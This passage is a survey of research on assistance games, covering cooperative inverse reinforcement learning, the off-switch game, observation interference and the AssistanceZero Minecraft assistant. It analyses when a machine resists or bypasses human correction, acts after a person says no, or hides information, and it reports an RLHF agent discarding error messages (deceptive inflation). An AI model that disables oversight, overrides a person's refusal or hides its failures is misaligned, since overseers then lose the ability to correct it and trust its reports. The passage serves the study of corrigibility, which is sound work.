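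This turns the game into a problem for one planner that doesn't know the full state, called a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. Its hidden states are pairs of a world state and a θ, so 100 world states and 20 reward functions make 2,000 pairs. To plan optimally, the machine only needs to keep track of the current world state and the posterior.

A bigger obstacle is the number of rules the coordinator has to choose from at every step. If the person has four actions and there are 20 reward functions, there are 4²⁰ rules, or about a trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the person has full information to cut the computation by an exponential factor without losing optimality. The method also allows for people who make mistakes.

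The coordinator's plan is the best one the two players could agree on before the person learns θ. Real people haven't agreed to such a plan, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program them to follow one.

### Why an expert may teach badly

In the same paper's main example, a robot helps someone make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot's prior over θ is uniform between 0 and 1. She goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

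An expert working alone would make two staples whenever θ is below 0.5. A robot that expects this behavior would conclude from the two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, plan for the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If θ is 0.49, she would prefer 50 of each. She can get them by making one of each herself, which signals that she is nearly indifferent.

| Her choice when θ = 0.49 | Value of her items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
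|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 | 51 |

She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Making two staples leads to a total reward of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51, so she should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do this only at 0.5. So although ordinary IRL is the robot's best response to an expert, a person working with a robot that uses IRL can do better than act as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach instead of just doing the task well.

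They also tested this in a simulated navigation task. A person steers a robot around a grid, and the robot infers the reward with maximum-entropy IRL and then acts alone. An expert goes straight to the most rewarding place and stays there, so the robot learns little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration also passes through other rewarding places. Over 500 random reward functions, teaching led to more accurate inferred rewards and better behaviour than expert demonstrations did. It worked best when the robot's model of the person assumed a moderate amount of noise. If the model assumed perfect behaviour, the robot couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best path, and if it assumed random behaviour, the robot learned nothing.

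### When the person cannot correct the robot

A robot that assumes the person it is watching is an expert can leave her with no way to correct it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. She wants either a shape that needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top.

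An expert who wants the first shape must place a block at the side. One who wants the L could start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the first shape is b, its posterior after seeing a block at the side is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 this is only 0.33, so the robot adds a block on top and finishes an L. If she had started with a block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted an L and added the side block. Whenever b is below a third, she gets an L whatever she does, even if the robot assumes that she never makes mistakes.

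The robot can avoid this by assuming that she anticipates its reaction. Someone who wants an L does better to start on top, because a block there can't be mistaken for the start of the first shape. With a slightly noisy robot and b = 0.2, starting on top is worth 1.76 to her and starting at the side only 1.32. Someone who wants the first shape does better to start at the side. If she reliably picks the better starting position, the robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the first shape, whatever its prior.

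Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning solves the game exactly if every goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off. The office-supplies example fails the second condition, because making one of each left her 0.02 worse off. The robot's certainty also depends on her being reliable and reasoning about the robot as it expects.

### The off-switch game

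The block-building robot's inferences had the same effect as ignoring the person, although it wasn't designed to do that. A machine can avoid correction more drastically by disabling its off switch. A machine with a fixed reward function often has a reason to do this, since it can't collect the reward while it is off.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when a machine does better by leaving its off switch working. The machine is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows U and chooses rationally, she allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0) over the machine's beliefs about U.

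In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by Stuart Russell, in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks that U, the booking's value to Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 percent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because it avoids a 40 percent chance of a booking worth −20 on average.

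The general result follows from

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the machine can do without her. The two sides are equal only if the machine assigns zero probability to U being negative or zero probability to U being positive. Otherwise, the action could be good or bad, and a machine facing a rational person gains by leaving the switch alone.

### When the incentive to wait runs out

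The gain shrinks as the machine becomes more confident, and human error can then outweigh it. Neth considers a case where Alice gives the wrong answer with some small probability, because she is misheard or misjudges what she would enjoy. The last column shows how often she must be wrong before booking at once becomes the better choice.

| Assistant's range for U | Value of booking at once | Value of asking a rational Alice | Error rate at which booking wins |
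|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Answering also takes Alice's time. If that lowers her reward by more than 0.5, the assistant in the second row should book without asking, even if she always answers correctly.

An assistant can also listen to a person without deferring to her. If Alice's error rate is 2 percent, the assistant in the second row would still book after hearing her say no. There is then an 84 percent chance that she dislikes the hotel, but on average she would lose only 5 if she does and gain 45 if she doesn't, so the booking is worth about 2.8.

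A related objection is that the machine could disable the switch first, learn what the person wants by watching her, and then act without consulting her. Once it has learned everything it can from her, it has no reason to defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised the objection, and Russell's research group at Berkeley.

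If the machine has learned Alice's preferences correctly, it will mostly do what she wants, so she loses little by not being asked (0.5 on average in the second row). This no longer holds if the machine is confident and wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Ryan Carey that a machine with a wrong prior about the person's values or rationality can resist correction even inside an assistance game. Neth argues that this defeats much of the purpose of making the machine uncertain, which was to protect people when designers can't write down the right reward function. The protection depends on the prior, and the right prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

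Neth argues convincingly that nothing guarantees the machine will always defer. The argument is weaker against uncertainty as a practical safeguard, because observation often leaves some uncertainty. Unlimited trips past the original rug left one robot only 88 percent sure that it should go round the improved one, so it would still gain by asking. But it would have no reason to ask if its prior had ruled out the right answer.

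### When a helpful machine hides information

The games so far assume that both players see the whole state. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) lets each player see only part of it. Sometimes the shared reward is enough to make the machine reveal its failures. In one example, the machine tries to install CUDA with logging switched off, and the installation succeeds half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't.

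Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she shouldn't run it. If the machine turns logging on, she can choose to run it only after a success, which is worth 0.5 on average. The machine's best policy is therefore to turn logging on. The RLHF agent with the same software instead learned to discard its error messages, which is a case of deceptive inflation.

But a machine that shares her goals may also do best by hiding information from her. Emmons and colleagues say that an action *interferes* with observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and give the person more information. In their example, she asks for a list of the CUDA versions she can install. Only the machine knows which ones work with her other software, and it can't message her. It can only remove versions from the list. If one of four available versions is compatible, she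 has a one in four chance of picking it from the full list, but she is certain to pick it if the machine removes the other three.

This seems to contradict the classic theorem that more information never makes a single decision-maker worse off, because she can always ignore it. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the machine's whole policy. The single act of removing three versions leaves her with less information about what is available. But if she knows that the machine always removes incompatible versions, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list.

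They prove that some optimal pair of policies never interferes in this broader sense. If the machine's policy withholds information for no benefit, one can replace it with a more informative policy, and the person can ignore whatever the old policy would have hidden. The machine doesn't even need to remove versions if it has no private information or can freely tell her everything it knows. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the machine is likely to still have some incentive to filter.

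A person who knows the policy isn't deceived by the short list. Someone who doesn't will still install the right version but may believe no others exist. If she later changes her other software, that false belief could lead her to a bad choice.

The machine may also interfere to find out what she wants. Emmons and colleagues describe a user choosing between two computers, both built for ordinary processors. The machine can make one look like a graphics computer, and her choice reveals a preference that it can use when scheduling her later jobs. This helps only if she picks whichever option looks better at the time. If she deliberately used her choices to send information, or could state her preference, the machine wouldn't need to disguise the computer.

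### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

Boltzmann rationality creates a reason to hide information even when neither player has private information. In another of Emmons and colleagues' examples, a person chooses between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The machine can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she values the better setting at its average, 4.

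With β = 1, the summary is worth

4 × σ(4) = 3.93

and the manual is worth

½ × 1 × σ(1) + ½ × 7 × σ(7) = 3.86

so the machine should show her the summary. The manual makes her almost perfect when 7 is at stake, but she picks the wrong setting 27 percent of the time when only 1 is at stake. With the summary, she is wrong 1.8 percent of the time in both cases.

The result depends on β. With β = 0.1, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.40, because a less reliable person benefits more from knowing when the stakes are high. A machine with the wrong β could therefore hide a manual that would have helped her. The model also leaves out reading time, a more obvious reason to prefer a summary.

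Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper who sees one attribute of each product while the machine sees another. Hiding a product gives the shopper information about the attribute the machine sees, but prevents the shopper from seeing the other one. The more private information the machine had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

### The off switch with partial information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, apply the same change to the off switch. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the machine knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and stopping the machine has a payoff of 0.

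| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always waits, she doesn't know which code it has. On version 1.0, letting it run has an average payoff of −1, so she stops it. On version 2.0, the average payoff is 2, so she lets it run. The expected payoff of always waiting is 1.

The person and the machine do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. When it waits, she knows the code is modern and lets it run only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do without talking, so the machine should sometimes bypass a perfectly rational person who shares its goals.

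The machine could always defer to her without loss if she knew everything it knows, and would never need to defer if it knew everything she knows. But Garber and colleagues found a case where giving her more information does not make the machine defer more. In their example, there are three versions of the operating system and two types of code, with all six combinations equally likely.

| Her system | Running type A | Running type B |
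|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

When she can see only the first digit of the version number, the machine should always wait for her decision. She allows the code on version 2.0 and stops it otherwise, and the expected payoff is 1. When she can see the full number, she can tell version 1.1 from version 1.0, and type B does serious damage on 1.0. The machine's best plan is then to run type A at once and wait only with type B, which she stops on version 1.0. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the machine now acts without consulting her half the time.

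With better information, the pair can run the code in a better set of cases, but they may be able to pick out those cases only if the machine sometimes acts alone. Giving the machine less information, or letting it send her a limited number of messages, can also make it defer less. These effects don't always depend on the person inferring anything from the machine's waiting. In this example, the best policies are the same if she ignores the fact that it waited.

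Whether less deference is bad depends on whether the payoffs describe everything the person cares about. If they do, bypassing her is in her interest. But Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function can leave out things she wants, perhaps including the ability to stop the machine. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) responds by adding a small set of separate utilities to the machine's objective, which guarantee deference in an adapted version of the game. These utilities protect the off switch directly, so the protection doesn't depend on what the machine infers about the person.

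### Solving a large game

For years researchers solved assistance games only in small worlds with a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) took on a game with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, set in the video game Minecraft. A player builds a house, and an assistant helps without having seen the plan. Each time either of them correctly places or removes a block, it adds 1 to the reward, and each mistake subtracts 1.

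Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a model of the player, which leaves the assistant with a POMDP to solve. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm did badly because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even the best version built only 7 percent of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but they warn that this could be dangerous because it gives the assistant a reason to stop the player from building.

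AssistanceZero separates learning the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each location and what the player will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses these predictions to compare possible actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant they trained to imitate a human helper. They tested both with a simulated player, on houses that neither assistant had seen in training.

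| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the others like them.

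Models of the player that assumed nearly optimal building predicted people's actions poorly and finished houses much too fast. Models trained to copy five people over 18 sessions predicted well but built too slowly. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best results by combining copying with planning.

The test favoured the method in some ways. The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the assistant's prior was about right, and the player could see everything the assistant built. The test also didn't include a comparison with full RLHF, which would have required people to judge single moves such as a step to the left. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots the same way, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the user's hidden task was done. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly if the judge could see what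 the user had missed.

### What efficient algorithms can guarantee

AssistanceZero has no proof that it finds a good policy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with such a proof, for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1.

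The two of them have to develop a shared code, in which each of her actions leads to a useful response. With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ possible codes, or pairs of policies, which is about 30 billion. But each extra action–response pair that she can choose from adds less value the more good pairs she already has, and fast approximation methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns.

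Over T rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4). If the players start with a shared map from the person's sequences of actions to the assistant's policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall over 10,000 rounds averages 0.1 per round in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

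Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 63 percent unless RP = NP. Most computer scientists doubt this equality, which would mean fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The limit concerns the hardest games, so an algorithm may still do better in a particular game. In the block-building example, the robot can reach the best possible result.

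The guarantee depends on stronger assumptions about both players than most assistance games do. The assistant sees the reward after every round, whereas a machine that learns from people usually has to infer it. The person has to follow an algorithm under which she rarely changes her policy, so that the assistant has time to learn what her actions mean.
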